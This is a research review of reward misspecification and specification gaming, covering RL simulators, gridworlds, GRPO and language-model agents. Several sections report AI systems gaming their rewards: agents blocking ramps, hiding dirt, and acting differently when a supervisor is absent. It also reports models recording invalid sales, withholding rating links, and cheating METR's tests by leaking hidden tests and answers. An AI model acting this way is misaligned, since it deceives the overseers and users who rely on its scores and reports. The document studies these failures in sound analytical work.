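Earlier controlled tests had often used very small environments, such as a boat race on a 3 × 3 grid. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used more complex simulators to test whether more capable agents exploit a bad reward more. Their four tasks involved a motorway with human-like drivers and a few learning cars, an epidemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each with a deliberate flaw. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights (misweighting). Others measured the same concern by a different quantity (ontological error) or measured the right quantity in too few places (scope).

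For every proxy, they trained agents with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, then scored each agent on the true reward.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
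| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | Ontological | No | No |
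| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of the four sudden drops were in the traffic simulator, so the evidence that they occur in other environments is limited to one case.

The ramp-blocking cars described in the previous section come from this study. With a small network, the learning car merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, but with a larger one it stopped on the ramp. Stopping can raise the reward, which is average speed, because the cars on the main road outnumber the car on the ramp. If ten cars drive at 90 km/h while one stands still, the average is 82 km/h. If all eleven drive at 75 km/h to make room for the merge, the average is only 75 km/h, even though every car gets through.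 Anyone who tested this reward only on small networks would have seen cars merging as intended.

In the epidemic task, the agent decided each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored better on the proxy reward, which omitted political cost. The true reward included it, on the assumption that people resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection. In the later version of the task used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections.

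The diabetes result depends even more on the choice of true reward. The proxy measured a patient's risk of dangerous glucose levels, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the patient's expected bill, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The safer treatment cost more, so they counted it as a failure. This makes sense for a patient who cannot afford the insulin. Someone who puts health first could treat glucose risk as the true reward and the bill as the proxy, and conclude that the larger networks did better.

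The result was different in Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which let them survive without shooting.

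To check their findings on network size, Pan and colleagues tried other measures of capability. In Riverraid, they trained agents on a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. With longer training, the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing for infections gave the agent better information and had a similar but slight effect.

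Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, both for agents less than 1 per cent of the way through training and for fully trained ones. It was positive in most cases, though lower after training. The exception was the merging task, where the proxy reward, based on average speed, correlated negatively with the true reward, based on commuting time. The same correlation was positive for the human-like driving that Laidlaw and colleagues took as their reference, so whether average speed looks like a reasonable proxy depends on the driving policy used to measure the correlation.

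A sudden drop is hard to foresee by extrapolating from smaller agents, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect a bad policy by comparing its choices with those of a trusted, moderately good one. A detector that guesses at random would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 50 per cent of the time. The best detector for the epidemic task scored 88 per cent there but only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. Each of the three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

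Later work by Laidlaw and colleagues uses the traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks to compare ways of training an agent on a bad proxy, as does *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. These comparisons support the claim that agents exploit these rewards, but they are weak evidence about thresholds in network size.

### How designers arrive at a bad reward

Designers often use a proxy because the real goal gives an agent too little to learn from. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from a reward for this alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

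A reward for intermediate steps needs tuning, and designers mostly tune by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92 per cent of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward function this way. They also studied the process in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

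Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

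The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking without ever eating, for a true score of zero. The agent can collect 0.3 on nearly every step this way, or up to 60 points in a run, whereas a trip to the food risks steps at −1 if it becomes thirsty on the way. The numbers look sensible as ratings of how good each state is, and most participants (83 per cent) reasoned about them in this way, although the algorithm maximises the sum over the whole run.

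Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one algorithm and fail with another. They tried 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and ranked them by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared rankings across four algorithms, using 107 reward functions, and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

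The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In the most striking example, a participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 over training with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

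This was a one-hour exercise in a single grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to a professional team with months to work, though the habits may. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, so participants did not need to add rewards for drinking, but 97 per cent of them added something anyway. Booth and colleagues did not test whether stronger agents would exploit the tuned rewards. But trial and error with one agent reveals only the exploits that agent finds, and Pan and colleagues' traffic results show that a larger network may find others.

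### Penalising a known exploit

Once designers have seen an exploit, they can add a penalty for it. Osei (2026) tried this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simple version of the office robot that hides messes. The robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry one patch at a time to the bin or cover a patch with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that do not look dirty to a sensor, capped at 24. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

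An agent trained on the sensor reading for 500 episodes ended with a reading of 23 and no deliveries. It had covered two patches, but a reading of 23 means that three had disappeared from the sensor's view. The agent had presumably picked up the third and never delivered it, although the paper's tally omits that patch.

Osei then charged the agent 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt at the end of the run. Apart from a bonus for moving towards the dirt or the bin, the agent's options for a patch were now worth the following:

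- deliver it: 1 point from the sensor and no penalty, so 1
- cover it: 1 − 2 = −1
- pick it up and keep it: 1 − 2 = −1
- leave it alone: 0

The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, with the same sensor reading of 23 as before. The paper concludes that the agent no longer hid or abandoned dirt, but its figures support only the claim about hiding. They include one unit of penalty for an agent that covered nothing, so it must have ended the run still holding a patch. Discounting may be part of the reason. At the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a 2-point penalty 14 steps in the future is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.98 now, slightly less than the point the agent gains by picking up the dirt. Over a 40-step run, picking up a patch and abandoning it could still earn more discounted reward than leaving it on the floor.

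It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of a robot that delivers dirt properly. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations with the agent's own experience, and deliveries fell back towards the first agent's number. This suggests that the penalty discouraged covering, but that the agent learned much of how to deliver from the demonstrations. Osei used a single layout and makes no claim about other layouts.

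In this grid world, the sensor's total gain always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. Stopping the agent after K penalised events would therefore guarantee at least as many deliveries as the sensor's gain minus K. Osei proves this but leaves this stopping rule for future work. The guarantee requires a complete list of the ways to fool the sensor, which was possible here because the designer had built them in. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints and weights.

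### Language-model agents in 2026

Language models that write code and use tools now face tasks with the same weaknesses, because a program or a customer's rating often determines whether they count as successful. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service assistant is supposed to end every conversation with a rating link, but can raise its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. Two others use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only if it is written to satisfy the faulty one.

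Every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To look for a cause, the experimenters compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In all four pairs, the second model exploited the scoring more, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms.

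The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. The training tasks may also have rewarded similar exploits, or the style of reasoning that the training produces may lead to them, but the study cannot separate these two explanations.

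When the experimenters told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented article summaries fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. Explicitly forbidding the particular exploit lowered the overall rate for all models except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Neither instruction worked as well on the programming problems. Outside an experiment, users would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

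Exploits also make it harder to measure what a model can do. The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

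The estimate depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Each choice has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models in software and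 research work.

METR also notes that the wording of the instructions and the surrounding software can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result. METR was somewhat reassured that this model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

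## Agents that take too much of a resource

Many of the exploited rewards in games counted something, such as targets hit, damage done or monsters killed. A count can rise without limit, but people usually have a limited use for the thing counted. The orchard agent gets the same reward for the hundredth apple as for the first, even though a household can eat only so many apples in a week and each extra one is worth less to it. Stripping the tree may also do harm if the neighbours eat from it too.

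A constructed example puts numbers on this. An agent can take between 0 and 10 apples. The proxy reward is the number taken, n. The true value is n minus 3 for each apple beyond the fifth:

V(n) = n − 3 × max(0, n − 5)

| Apples taken = proxy reward | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −5 |

The best choice is to take 5 apples, which gives a true value of 5. Each apple after the fifth adds 1 to the proxy but subtracts 2 from the true value. An agent that maximises the proxy takes all 10, which gives a true value of −5, worse than taking none.

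The proxy and the true value are equal up to five apples. An unskilled agent that never manages to take more than five therefore can't show how they differ beyond that point, as with the small networks in the traffic task. Comparison data from the trained agent has the opposite gap, because people comparing its clips never see it stop at five.

Capping the reward at 5 points would not fully solve the problem, because the agent would earn 5 points for taking any number of apples from 5 to 10 and have no reason to prefer one number to another. The reward has to fall after the fifth apple to make stopping the better choice, and the designers have to know that five is the limit.

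### Competition between what the reward counts and what it omits

The penalty in the apple example can also be seen as the value of the apples left on the tree, which the proxy does not count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this kind of omission in general. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward given to a robot mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. Their model makes five assumptions:

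- The person's utility U increases with every attribute.
- A constraint C limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. More of one attribute therefore leaves less room for the others.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy increases with each attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

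By the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state under this robot, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed room to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the apple example, the apples taken and the apples left add up to 10, so the theorem implies that none will be left.

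A minimum may be harmless, so the second theorem gives conditions under which the person must end up badly off. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. If this holds, then for any u, however low, optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below when at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

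The proof uses the set of states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value. From there, the robot can again take a little from an omitted attribute and add to one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set, where utility is below u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy also ends up with utility below u.

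Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that no attribute can go below zero, that the system starts with a varied and healthy feed, and that it moves smoothly along the limit:

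| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Proxy's maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the feed started with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being. It then falls below its starting level. The loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, just as the loss in the apple example stops at −5 when the tree is bare. Utility can become "arbitrarily low", as in the second theorem, only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse.

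The theorems do not apply when one of the assumptions fails:

- *The trade never becomes a bad one.* Let utility be the sum of two attributes that can total at most 10. The robot can move any amount from one to the other and utility stays at 10. The compactness condition fails because the states with a total of 10 stretch on without end.
- *The omitted attribute does not compete.* A robot that fetches books gains nothing by making the house colder, so the argument gives it no reason to do so.
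- *The robot stops early.* The theorems describe the end of optimisation. A weak robot, or one that people switch off at the right moment, could leave the feed in the second row of the table.

The first assumption, that people always want more of everything, can hold even when an agent takes too many apples, if the harm comes from what the agent uses up by taking them. It does not hold in cases like overeating, where the excess itself is harmful, although a reward that counts only meals would go wrong there too.

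Two remedies follow from the model. Designers can require the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a list of those attributes. They can also replace the proxy at intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by how much of the constraint that uses up. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so it starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity. The designers should stop the robot or change its reward when all four levels reach 5, because the sensitivities are then equal.

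A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is certain to help for a while if the robot does not waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Without the condition on waste, the robot might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe plan is to switch it off at once. The method is also demanding for the designers, who must judge how much a little more well-being would be worth, even though they left it out because it was hard to measure.

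### A simulated human who objects to the picking

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) uses a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by pressing a button that collects apples. Once the agent has taken too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back, which reduces the agent's reward. A second button switches on an electric fence, which reduces the reward at every step while it is on. If the human tries to take an apple during that time, the fence scares the human away and then switches off.

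The best strategy is to switch on the fence only when the human is about to become angry. If the agent switches it on too early, it loses reward on a fence it does not need, and if it waits too long, it loses apples. The agent therefore gets more reward by detecting the human's anger, but the reward gives it no reason to care about that anger except to protect its apples.

Wichers wanted to know whether such an agent represents the human's state in a form that people could use to build a better reward. He trained a classifier to separate cases where the human was content from cases where the human was angry or scared off. Its inputs were the *activations* of the agent's last hidden layer, the numbers that the network computes just before it evaluates the possible actions. He trained other classifiers on different inputs for comparison. Each classifier learned from only 50 labelled examples.

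He scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen case of a content human higher than a randomly chosen case of an angry or frightened one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Agent's activations | 0.93 |
| Best single activation | 0.88 |
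| Image of the grid world | 0.80 |
| Agent's estimates of the value of each action | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent that lost no reward when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| Compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The second-to-last row is the important control. That agent saw the same kind of image and learned to collect apples, but was not penalised when the human got angry. Its activations were no better than the raw image. This suggests that the first agent's advantage came from having to predict the human, rather than just from training on these images.

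The agent receives the grid world as an image, so its activations probably contain no information about the human that the image lacks. Its long training presumably put that information into a form that a classifier could learn to use from 50 examples. With thousands of labelled images, the gap between classifiers trained on activations and those trained on images might shrink or disappear.

Wichers suggested using the classifier as a new reward, training the agent further and repeating the process, but left this for later work. He and three collaborators reported a follow-up in *Extraction of human preferences* (2021). In the apple world, a classifier made by further training part of the agent's network again predicted the human's state better than a network trained on the image alone. They then tried VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. A monster stood in for the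 human, and the classifier had to tell whether the monster was attacking the agent or an infected marine. None of the methods that used the agent's network beat the image-only network in this setting, and the team gave up the approach.

The positive result therefore comes from one simple grid world and one simulated preference, and it concerns only prediction. Neither study tested whether a reward built from the classifier would make the agent take fewer apples, or measured how the over-picking affected the mix of situations the labelled examples came from.

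### Rewards that penalise excess

A more direct approach is to write the limit into the reward. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents grid worlds for testing whether agents can handle such limits. Some objectives are *homeostatic*, meaning that a quantity, such as food or water in the body, should stay within a range. In one test, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much. In another, food grows back more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone, so an agent that eats too fast destroys its supply.

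For objectives with no natural upper limit, such as money, Pihlakas uses *diminishing returns*, where each further unit is worth less than the one before. This gives the agent a reason to balance its objectives. If the value of each of two goods is the square root of the amount collected, ten units split evenly are worth 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5, while ten units of one good are worth √10 ≈ 3.2. If the agent just added up the units, it would score 10 either way and could ignore one of the goods.

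Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions, and that scoring several such objectives together should rule out specification gaming in these grid worlds. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a related assumption, that a bounded reward is safe because an agent cannot gain much by gaming it. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it had three artificial needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned reward for reducing it. The total drive D was the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step was the drop in D:

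r = D before the step − D after the step

When these rewards are added up over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving D at the start minus D at the end. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero without any progress on the task. Without this action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task. With it, only 2 of 80 did. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the action and none of 20 did with it. The agents that failed also earned less reward than they could have. On each of 200 sampled layouts with the reset action available, some route to the goal earned at least 1.46 in total, roughly twice the most that a run could earn without reaching the goal.

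With the bounded reward, solving the task remained the best policy, as intended, but the learning algorithm did not find it, and the trained agents' choices stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, agents solved the task again in every run. The result shows that a bounded reward can fail with a standard algorithm, but not how often it would in practice, because the shortcut was deliberately easy to use and always available, and the tasks were small.

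In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, similar problems in text form. At each of 100 steps, the model received a few numbers and replied with the amount to harvest or consume. In the sustainability test, the instructions explained that potatoes left in the ground would produce more potatoes. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many and slow their regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock reach its maximum and then take too few, often in a repeating pattern of two, three and four.

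GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku largely succeeded at keeping a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they sometimes let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini at first kept both close to their targets of 100. Later it consumed 15 units of the second in a step, then 20, then 25, and near the end 325. The second quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the first was 3 above. In the test with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into one objective from the eleventh step of one run and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint that balancing the objectives is better improved performance but did not prevent such runs.

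Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as resembling a runaway optimiser. The runaway sequence also fits another explanation they list, that the model was continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. After 15, 20, 25, a model continuing the pattern would keep adding five, whether or not it was maximising anything. The tables show selected runs and the paper reports no overall failure rates. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

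### Several agents and one resource

Agents that share a resource can exhaust it even when none of them has a badly written reward and each does exactly what its owner wants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this failure as agents "independently and rationally pursuing their principals' objectives" and degrading what they share. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. One of the paper's examples is a team of software agents that draw on a fixed daily budget of paid calls to an online service.

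The most widely used test of whether language models take too much of a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, five fishers share a lake with 100 tons of fish for twelve months. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each fisher takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills, so each can catch 120 tons over the year.

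A fisher who takes an extra ton gains the full ton, but the next month's stock is 2 tons smaller, and an equal share of that loss is 0.4 tons for each fisher. A fisher who looks only one month ahead therefore sees a net gain of 0.6 tons, while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them. If nobody cuts back afterwards, the shortage doubles every month. The stock at the start of each month is 100, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36 tons, so in the seventh month the lake can no longer supply everyone's 10 tons. Over the whole year, the fisher who took the extra ton also loses heavily. Whether over-fishing is rational thus depends on how far ahead an agent looks and whether it expects the others to hold back.

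Piatti and colleagues found that older openly available models did not get that far. All seven of the Llama and Mistral models they tested emptied the lake in the first month, for an average catch of 20 tons each out of a possible 120. More recent models do better under similar rules. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. What remained after each round doubled, up to $120, and the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. An agent's payoff for a round was

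payoff = amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

An agent that takes $3 more gains 1, but every agent's share of the remainder, including its own, falls by 0.75. The taker is 0.25 better off in that round and the other three together are 2.25 worse off. Borah also ran versions with unequal power. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit as everyone else. A "king" also chose last and could take everything left. The table gives the percentage of five runs in which the pool survived all twelve rounds.

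| Model | Four equals | One boss | One king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Five of these six models sustained the pool in every run when the agents had equal power, so success in that setting is weak evidence of how a model will act when it has more power. Each cell covers five runs, so the differences between individual models are uncertain, but the decline from the first column to the last is large.

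The usual remedies for overuse of a commons are rules for the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. Teaching a single agent restraint may achieve little, because less restrained agents can take what it leaves. Group rules address agents that profit from taking too much, but the kings in Borah's experiment often did not profit. With GPT-4o mini as king, the pool lasted one round and all four agents together earned 42. When the agents were equals, the same model earned about 258 per agent, so the king would have done far worse even if it had received all 42. Its payoff was correctly specified and would have rewarded restraint over twelve rounds, so the failure was in planning rather than in the reward or the incentives of a commons.

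## Why an agent gets stuck on an exploit

Only some of the agents described so far were stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would score higher. People often use the term for agents that keep repeating an exploit. It fits the agents in Metoyer's experiment that kept resetting their artificial needs, because they earned less proxy reward than they could have by reaching the goal. By contrast, the CoastRunners boat that OpenAI trained earned more by circling than it could have by finishing the course, so its reward gave it no incentive to stop.

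### Exploits that pay more, the same or less

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small test environments in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. Each environment has a proxy reward, called the *observed reward*, and a true reward that the agent never receives, called the *hidden reward*. Three of the environments show that whether an agent gets stuck on an exploit can depend heavily on how much observed reward the intended behaviour earns.

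In Absent Supervisor, the short route to a goal crosses a penalty tile. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see whether it is there. Crossing the tile deducts 30 points from the observed reward only if the supervisor is present, but it always deducts 30 points from the hidden reward, because the designers want the agent to behave the same way in both cases. The published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 1 for each step. The short route takes three steps and the long one nine, so without a supervisor the observed reward is 47 for the short route and 41 for the long one.

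In Boat Race, a track of eight cells surrounds a wall. Every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point with every step. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can also step on and off a single arrow cell repeatedly. Both strategies produce the same sequence of rewards, +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so their returns are equal under any discount factor.

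In Island Navigation, the observed reward is correct. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A run ends early if the agent walks into the water.

| Environment | Poor behaviour | Proxy reward for it | Proxy reward for the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, unsupervised | Crossing the penalty tile | 47 | 41 |
| Boat Race, 50 steps | Stepping on and off one arrow | 25 | 25 |
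| Island Navigation | Entering the water after two steps | −2 | about 45 |

Only the agent in the water is in a local optimum of its reward, and it is the only one for which better optimisation leads to the behaviour the designers want. In Boat Race, the reward does not favour either strategy, so the outcome depends on other things, such as which one the agent learns first.

In Absent Supervisor, better optimisation of the proxy reward can lower the true reward. An agent that always takes the long route earns 41 points of each. The best policy for the proxy takes the short route whenever the supervisor is away, which earns an average of 44 points of proxy reward but only 29 of true reward. Gaining 3 points of proxy reward therefore lowers the true reward by 12. Pan and colleagues' larger networks lowered the true reward in the traffic task for the same reason, since blocking the ramp earned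 more proxy reward.

Leike and colleagues similarly note that an agent has an incentive to overcome anything that prevents it from collecting reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Designers can often find out whether the reward is at fault by performing the intended behaviour themselves, or scripting it, and scoring it with the proxy. If the intended behaviour scores lower than the agent's behaviour, the reward needs to change. If it scores higher, the agent has failed to find or learn behaviour that already earns more reward.

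### How early reward locks in a behaviour

An agent can miss the intended behaviour even when that behaviour would earn more reward than the exploit, because training reinforces only the actions the agent has tried.

1. The agent tries many actions, and some easy behaviour earns a little reward.
2. That reward is above the average so far, so the update makes the behaviour more probable.
3. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the alternatives become less probable.
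4. The average reward rises, and clumsy attempts at an alternative now fall below it. The update then discourages them directly.
5. The alternatives become so rare that whole batches contain none of them, and the algorithm has nothing better to compare the easy behaviour with.

An agent can get stuck on an exploit because training favours or discourages an alternative according to how well the agent performs it now. Suppose an agent in an orchard can gather fallen apples for 10 points or climb a ladder for 30, but it falls off the ladder 95 per cent of the time and then earns nothing. Climbing is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points on average, so training discourages it until the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. But the agent can improve only by climbing. If training cuts its attempts from half of all runs to one in a hundred, successful climbs fall from one run in 40 to one in 2,000.

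Long detours are worse. Suppose the better behaviour requires eight particular steps in a row, the agent chooses each of them with probability 0.1, and no reward arrives before the end. The probability of the whole sequence is

0.1⁸ = 0.00000001,

or once in 100 million attempts. If early training on an exploit then reduces the probability of just the first step to 0.01, the sequence occurs once in a billion attempts. Raising all eight probabilities to 0.2 would bring it down to once in about 390,000. The result would be quite different if every correct step earned some reward of its own. The agent could then learn the detour one step at a time, and each new step would turn up in about one attempt in ten.

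### When every attempt scores the same

Many developers now train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which makes the last step of this process easy to see. The algorithm takes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. The *advantage* of an attempt, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages it, is given in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) as

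A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three attempts at Island Navigation wander for 50 steps and earn −50, while a fourth enters the water after two steps and earns −2. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others each get −0.58, so the model learns to enter the water. If a later group contains three attempts that enter the water and one that reaches the goal for 45 points, the successful attempt also gets +1.73. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a gain of 48 points, 47 points or even 1 point gives the same advantage. The algorithm would therefore strongly reinforce an attempt that reaches the goal, but only if the model produces one.

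If all four attempts enter the water after two steps, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would divide zero by zero, so developers usually set all the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. If developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, only that penalty still affects the update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the algorithm can learn only from tasks on which the attempts earn different rewards.

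In Boat Race, if a group contains three attempts that step on and off one arrow perfectly and one that completes perfect laps, all four earn 25 points in 50 steps. The laps therefore get no reinforcement, even though the model has found them.

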